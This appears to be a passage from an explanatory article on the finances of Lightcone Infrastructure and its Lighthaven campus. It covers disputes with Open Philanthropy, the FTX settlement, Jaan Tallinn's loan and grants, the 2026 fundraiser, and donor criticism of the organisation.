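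Moskovitz doubted that separation would protect him, since outsiders had linked him with FTX's founder even though FTX ran its own foundation. He hoped Open Philanthropy would gain enough donors to stop being synonymous with Good Ventures. He argued that his power over it came from the lack of other funding rather than from formal control. He offered to leave its board, or to expand it so that his vote counted for less, but he still wanted to decide what happened to his own money.

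One participant in the discussion thought Habryka was too pessimistic, because many think tanks have started with a single backer and later advised many. Another, writing anonymously, had heard that managers told Open Philanthropy's staff to drop the excluded areas rather than look for other donors. Berger answered that Open Philanthropy was open to working in those areas with new funders, and that his announcement had twice invited them to get in touch.

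Later events partly support both sides. Funding from other donors grew in 2025, roughly as Moskovitz had hoped. But by Habryka's account Lightcone remained excluded, so the new money had not yet given Open Philanthropy the independence he thought it needed. Habryka has since gone back to building an alternative. In a conversation with Austin Chen, who was starting an incubator for software projects, he discussed plans for a better version of the S-Process, the method SFF uses to divide its money.

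### Whether the funders do more harm than good

Habryka's most sweeping claim was that the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were "quite bad for the world", and worse after the 2024 changes. He expected the vast majority of readers to disagree. One reader asked him to explain, since he had given reasons to think the grants were not the best available, but none to think they did harm.

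He answered in part that a funder can get many things right and still do harm on balance through a few large mistakes. He argued that Open Philanthropy had spent millions on growing effective altruism and AI safety without supporting the institutions that help those communities hold sane discussions, coordinate and learn. He compared it to a manager who hires too many people, neglects to train them, and is to blame when they wreck the company. He also thought that Open Philanthropy could have done more to prevent the FTX disaster or limit the damage, and that its cuts had fallen hardest on the people who did the most to repair the movement's reputation afterwards.

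Habryka's argument is consistent with his decision to close the Lightcone Offices, which he had come to fear were contributing to harmful growth. It also favors his own organization, because LessWrong is the sort of institution he thought Open Philanthropy was neglecting. It depends on a judgment about the movement's overall effect that is very hard to make. In another discussion, someone argued that efforts to build the field had probably done great harm if they led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Habryka found that plausible but not obvious. He said that anyone who blames the movement for the companies must also credit it with its benefits, such as a long public record of taking the danger seriously.

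After the podcast, a listener took Habryka to mean that Open Philanthropy would do a fine job if Good Ventures gave it more freedom. Habryka corrected the listener, saying he thought Open Philanthropy's effect was negative even setting Good Ventures' restrictions aside, although he was much less confident of that. He blamed this partly on how it had handled the restrictions and partly on other serious mistakes. He thought it would probably have been good for the world if Holden Karnofsky, its co-founder and former chief executive, had kept running it.

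## How Lighthaven has been financed since

Lightcone's money troubles had several causes, and the loss of Good Ventures' funding was not the largest. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund gave Lightcone more than Open Philanthropy gave it in a year, so FTX's collapse cost Lightcone more yearly income than the later cuts did, though nobody knows whether FTX would have kept giving at that rate. Settling a lawsuit that arose from the bankruptcy also reduced what Lightcone could expect from SFF, its one remaining large funder.

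### The settlement with the FTX estate

Lightcone settled for $1.7 million, about a third of the roughly $5 million the estate had sued for. In Lightcone's late 2024 fundraising appeal, Habryka wrote that this was around half of what FTX had given, and that legal fees had used up another 15%. The case had also taken most of his energy for a year.

Tallinn and SFF's parent organization provided the $1.7 million as an advance on future donations. Tallinn expects to recover $1.29 million of it by withholding half of each grant that SFF's recommenders propose for Lightcone, rather than through repayments. A recommendation of $1 million therefore brings in $500,000, and the recommenders must propose about $2.6 million in total before Lightcone gets full grants again. Tallinn thought it fairer to recover $1.29 million than the full sum, so the other $410,000 is in effect a gift.

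The recovery seems to be well advanced. Longterm Wiki's *Grant ASUgIfQ3EV* (2026) records $513,500 for Lightcone in SFF's 2024 round, and its *Grant to Lightcone Infrastructure* (2026) records $1,311,000 in the 2025 round. If Tallinn keeps half of each, he will have recovered about $910,000. The second figure appears to include a pledge to match other people's donations, so the exact amount recovered depends on how much Lightcone raises. Habryka wrote in December 2025 that a fully successful fundraiser would bring Lightcone very close to receiving full grants, which fits this estimate.

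SFF also bars recommenders from proposing money for their friends, which has historically ruled out about half of them in Lightcone's case. Without counting the effect of this rule, Habryka estimated "extremely roughly" in 2024 that Lightcone had kept a sixth of its 2022 funding, because two of its three main funders had gone and the settlement would take half of what the third, SFF, gave. That estimate treats the three funders as equal, but by the amounts Habryka listed for 2022, SFF had supplied only about a seventh of the yearly total. Half of SFF's share would be about 7% of Lightcone's 2022 funding.

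Lightcone shrank from an $8 million-a-year organization to a $3 million one. Some of the reduction was probably painless, since Lightcone had closed its offices and finished most of the renovation, but the pay cuts were painful. For six to eight months before the 2024 appeal, the staff worked for half their usual salaries on average. Habryka took no salary, and at the end of 2023 he gave Lightcone about $300,000 of his own money.

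Private donors filled much of the gap in 2023. The cryptocurrency investors Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb gave $1 million each, together nearly matching one year's funding from Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants. The blogger Scott Alexander gave $100,000.

### The campus accounts

Lighthaven itself did better than Habryka had planned. Lightcone Infrastructure's earlier appeal on the funding site Manifund reported $1.1 million in revenue over nine months. The campus had been open for less than a year and was already covering 70% of its costs while about 45% full. (The appeal itself did worse, raising $82,005 of the $1 million it asked for.)

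The later appeals give enough figures to compare Habryka's forecasts with what happened:

| | 2024 forecast | 2024 result | 2025 forecast | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs | $0.8M | $1.6M | $1.6M | $2.6M |
| Interest | $1.0M | $1.0M | $1.0M | $1.0M |
| Revenue | $1.0M | $1.8M | $2.6M | $3.2M |
| Shortfall | $0.8M | $0.8M | none | $0.4M |

Revenue and costs both exceeded Habryka's forecasts in 2024 and 2025. In 2024 they did so by the same amount, so the shortfall matched his prediction. He expected running costs to stay flat in 2025 because he saw many inefficiencies to fix and had already paid some one-off bills. They rose by $1 million instead, though Lightcone may just have assigned more of its spending to the campus in the later accounts.

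About $300,000 of the 2025 costs was property tax. Lightcone applied for an exemption in late 2024, and Habryka expected a decision to take two to three years. If the county grants it, Lightcone will get back the tax it paid while waiting, and the 2025 loss will shrink to about $100,000.

Without the interest on Tallinn's loan, Lighthaven would have made $600,000 in 2025. Its income therefore covers its running costs and a little over half the interest, but does not pay down the debt. Even if Lighthaven breaks even every year, Lightcone will still owe about $20 million. A LessWrong post from June 2026, which the pseudonymous critic CinnasVerses quoted on another forum, describes an interest-only mortgage held by "a philanthropist" and states that the property belongs to Lighthaven LLC, which Lightcone owns.

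The overall accounts for 2025 look worse than usual because Lightcone paid interest twice. It could not afford the $1 million payment due in November 2024 and negotiated a delay until March 2025. Lightcone needed $3.1 million in donations to cover that payment, the $400,000 campus shortfall, and $1.7 million for LessWrong and everything else. Its winter fundraiser brought in just over $2 million. In mid-2025, further money from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, a grant program for effective altruist projects, covered the late interest. Without that money, Lightcone would have borrowed against the building next door, at rates Habryka called "pretty bad".

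With only one interest payment due, Lightcone estimated that it would need about $2 million for 2026. Open Philanthropy's 2022 grants, at $2.25 million a year, would have covered that. Most of the need has little to do with the campus. In 2025, donors had to supply $2.1 million, excluding the late interest, and $1.7 million of that was for LessWrong and Lightcone's other projects.

Nearly all of that goes to staff. For 2025, Lightcone budgeted $1.4 million for six core staff, including payroll taxes and other costs, and only $120,000 for LessWrong's hosting and software. Habryka guessed that about 65% of the core staff's general work would go into LessWrong. One of his colleagues charged the other 35%, about $500,000, to Lighthaven. If the 2025 accounts exclude this amount, the true campus shortfall was closer to $900,000, but LessWrong and the other projects still needed more than that.

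Some donors had assumed that Lighthaven was a financial risk to LessWrong. One gave $500 in 2024, saying he valued the website but feared Lighthaven would drag it down. He doubled his gift after Habryka told him that he had it backwards and should worry more about LessWrong's costs endangering Lighthaven.

LessWrong has no obvious way to pay for itself. Habryka estimated that ordinary web advertising would bring in about $40,000 a year, against costs of more than $1 million.

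### The 2026 fundraiser

When Lightcone Infrastructure launched its next appeal in December 2025, it had less than a month's money in the bank. Habryka wanted $3 million. He said $2 million would keep everything going and leave room for another major project and one or two hires. With only $1.4 million, Lightcone would have to mortgage the building next door, which would cost about $70,000 a year in interest and up to $50,000 in lost revenue. If it raised less than that, he expected to close Lightcone and start selling Lighthaven. He promised to find a home for LessWrong's content but doubted he would want to run the site for long on a much smaller budget.

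SFF agreed to match up to $2.6 million in donations at 12.5%, adding at most $325,000. The rate was half the 25% Lightcone had applied for because Tallinn was keeping half of SFF's grants.

By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, a page on the donation site Every.org, showed $1,457,155 toward a $2 million goal. SFF's match on that amount would add about $180,000, if the page does not already count it. Lightcone also takes gifts by other routes, including large cryptocurrency transfers and donations through British charities, so this figure is a minimum. It is unclear whether the total reached $2 million, but the donations on this page alone exceeded the level below which Habryka would have sold the campus.

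Lighthaven was still open that autumn. In *Public hands*, a mocking dispatch for the Oakland Review of Books, Thornton (2026) described going to a Lighthaven event for "anthropology", the writer's code word for doing something disturbing.

### Tallinn as lender and donor

Lightcone no longer has to please Good Ventures, but it depends heavily on Tallinn. He could put pressure on Lightcone as a creditor as well as a donor, which Moskovitz never could.

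CinnasVerses objected that people who donate to Lightcone are really paying Tallinn's company, which would get a freshly renovated property if the donations stopped. CinnasVerses also inferred that Tallinn was claiming tax deductions for gifts to a charity whose largest expense was repaying his own loan. The first point fairly describes how a mortgage works. The second is partly wrong, since Lightcone pays interest on the loan but isn't repaying it, and core staff cost more than a year's interest in the 2025 budget.

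Lightcone owes Tallinn's company $1 million in interest every year, while SFF's 2025 recommendation would give Lightcone at most about $655,000 after Tallinn keeps his half. Tallinn has treated Lightcone generously so far, including by lending to it cheaply, and SFF's recommenders, who change from round to round, have some say in what it gets. But Lightcone has few alternatives if he changes his mind. Habryka thought the EA Infrastructure Fund was unlikely to give again because it was getting new leaders whom he expected to worry more about their reputation. Other new AI safety programs fund only research itself.

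### The loss of MATS

The campus has also relied heavily on one client, MATS, a program that trains new AI safety researchers. MATS booked parts of Lighthaven for five months in 2025 and paid about $1.2 million, nearly 40% of the roughly $3.1 million in event revenue. It then decided to hold its summer 2026 program in its own space.

MATS paid less per day than almost any other program, so Habryka expected its departure to raise revenue in the long run, but he doubted that Lightcone could fill the gap completely within 2026. He still forecast that the campus would take in $100,000 to $200,000 more than in 2025. That looks ambitious, because new bookings would first have to replace the lost MATS revenue.

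He told readers in late 2025 that bringing him an event could be nearly as useful as donating. For many weeks of 2026, he would value a $100,000 booking as highly as a $70,000 donation, because the campus would otherwise be partly empty. Smaller events were worth less because they take more staff time for the revenue they bring in.

Lightcone could also charge more. In 2024 it asked many of the groups it already knew for the most they would pay, estimated what their event would cost to host, and set the price halfway between the two. On average, these groups valued the venue at twice its cost to Lightcone. If an event cost $10,000 to host and was worth $20,000 to the organizer, the price was $15,000, and the organizer would have paid up to a third more.

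Habryka applied this ratio to all 2025 revenue and concluded that Lighthaven had been worth about $4.1 million to its clients, more than its $3.6 million cost. The estimate is cautious because the groups had a reason to understate what they would pay, but he had no evidence that the ratio applied to clients who had not negotiated this way. One commenter suggested charging regular clients nearly their maximum, because they would lose the whole benefit if Lighthaven closed.

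Lightcone's own events have roughly covered their costs. LessOnline, its yearly gathering for bloggers, broke even in 2024 and made $50,000 to $100,000 in 2025. Inkhaven, a residency where 41 writers each published a post every day for a month, lost about $50,000, mainly because Lightcone gave up rent it could have earned from someone else using the campus.

### Donations from people who use the campus

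In 2024 Habryka argued that LessWrong and Lighthaven should depend more on the people they had helped, and less on large philanthropists who give "through long chains of deference" with little direct knowledge of the work. He said many people had benefited when they were young and poor, and could now afford to give something back. He offered donors T-shirts, plaques and named parts of the grounds. A donor known as Drethelin gave $150,000 and received a named garden in return. Benches with plaques were so popular that Lightcone doubled the minimum gift to $2,000.

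About 600 people gave in that fundraiser, averaging over $3,000 each, so Lightcone still relied on fairly wealthy people. Six hundred donors are much less likely than one foundation to withdraw all at once, but individual donors change their minds too. One who had given $100,000 in 2024 gave nothing the next year, saying he was unenthusiastic about most of Lightcone's newer projects. One couple roughly doubled their gift to $100,000 in the same fundraiser, mostly because less of their wealth was tied up in private companies.

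Some donors wanted to support only Lighthaven, and others only LessWrong. Habryka replied that earmarking gifts for LessWrong would not change how much Lightcone spent there unless those gifts exceeded what it already planned to spend, because it could move its other money around.

Employees of AI companies may become a much larger source of funding. In December 2025 Habryka expected that Anthropic's staff would be able to sell shares during 2026, through a public offering or a buyback, and would give away billions of dollars a year. He did not want Lightcone to get more than about 40% of its funding from companies developing the most advanced AI or from their current employees. He made an exception for Google DeepMind's safety staff, whom he considered more independent. A commenter argued that twenty employees with differing opinions would be safer to depend on than one foundation. Habryka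 agreed, and wrote that he did "pretty intensely regret relying so much on Open Phil funding". But he thought people in the same social circle tend to believe the same things, so even twenty donors might threaten to leave together.

Another commenter wondered whether someone should plan a new AI safety forum that Coefficient Giving would fund. Habryka thought this was a bad idea because it would make shared infrastructure depend on one donor's political preferences.

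### The case against donating

On November 2, 2025, a month before the appeal, Mikhail Samin (2025) argued in *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure* that people who wanted to improve the world should give elsewhere. He later renamed the post *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*. LessWrong users voted its score down to −60, and Habryka listed Samin's objections in the appeal.

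Samin's main complaint was that Lighthaven had hosted an event where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke. Habryka had also told him that AI companies could rent the campus, perhaps at a higher price, even to recruit people to make AI more powerful. Samin said some of his friends regretted donating when they heard this, because they had thought they were supporting a place that helped protect humanity. He compared donating to a venue that rents to anyone with donating to a good hotel.

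Habryka answered angrily that Lighthaven was not neutral. It sought out clients whose work he valued and charged others extra, with "potentially enormous" premiums for events he considered harmful. DeepMind's safety team might get a discount and Anthropic's a small surcharge, while an OpenAI team working on more powerful AI would pay far more. But he would not stop a client from inviting someone he disagreed with, because doing so would pressure everyone near him to conform. He wrote that Altman had given people many reasons to exclude him, but not enough to justify cutting ties with those who had invited him.

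Samin quoted Habryka's 2024 statement that AI companies would pay a fair price "and maybe somewhat more as a tax", and asked when the policy had changed. Habryka said it had not. He accepted that someone could reasonably have taken the earlier statement to mean a modest surcharge, so donors who read it that way had some reason to be surprised.

Like Moskovitz the year before, Samin did not want to pay for a platform he objected to. But he had no complaint about Lightcone's honesty over Manifest. He thought hosting a festival with Richard Hanania was consistent with what Lightcone told its donors, whatever one thought of inviting him.

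Samin also considered Habryka hard to work with. He said he had told Habryka about another group's plans so that the two could coordinate, and only afterwards asked him to use the information for nothing else. Habryka refused, saying that he had already told some people and had never agreed to keep it private. Samin did not name the group or describe its plans, so readers cannot judge how much harm this did.

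His last objection was that LessWrong could run on much less money. Others agreed, and one put the necessary cost at a tenth or even a hundredth of what Lightcone spends. Habryka replied that he knew of no comparable site that cheap, and that moderators now had to sort through large numbers of AI-written submissions. He added that the site's first maintainers had largely stopped developing it around 2012, and that by 2016 its activity had fallen to about a quarter of its peak. He thought it would die within three or four years if Lightcone developed it much more slowly. The earlier decline shows that neglect can kill the site, but not that keeping it alive takes a team as large as Lightcone's.
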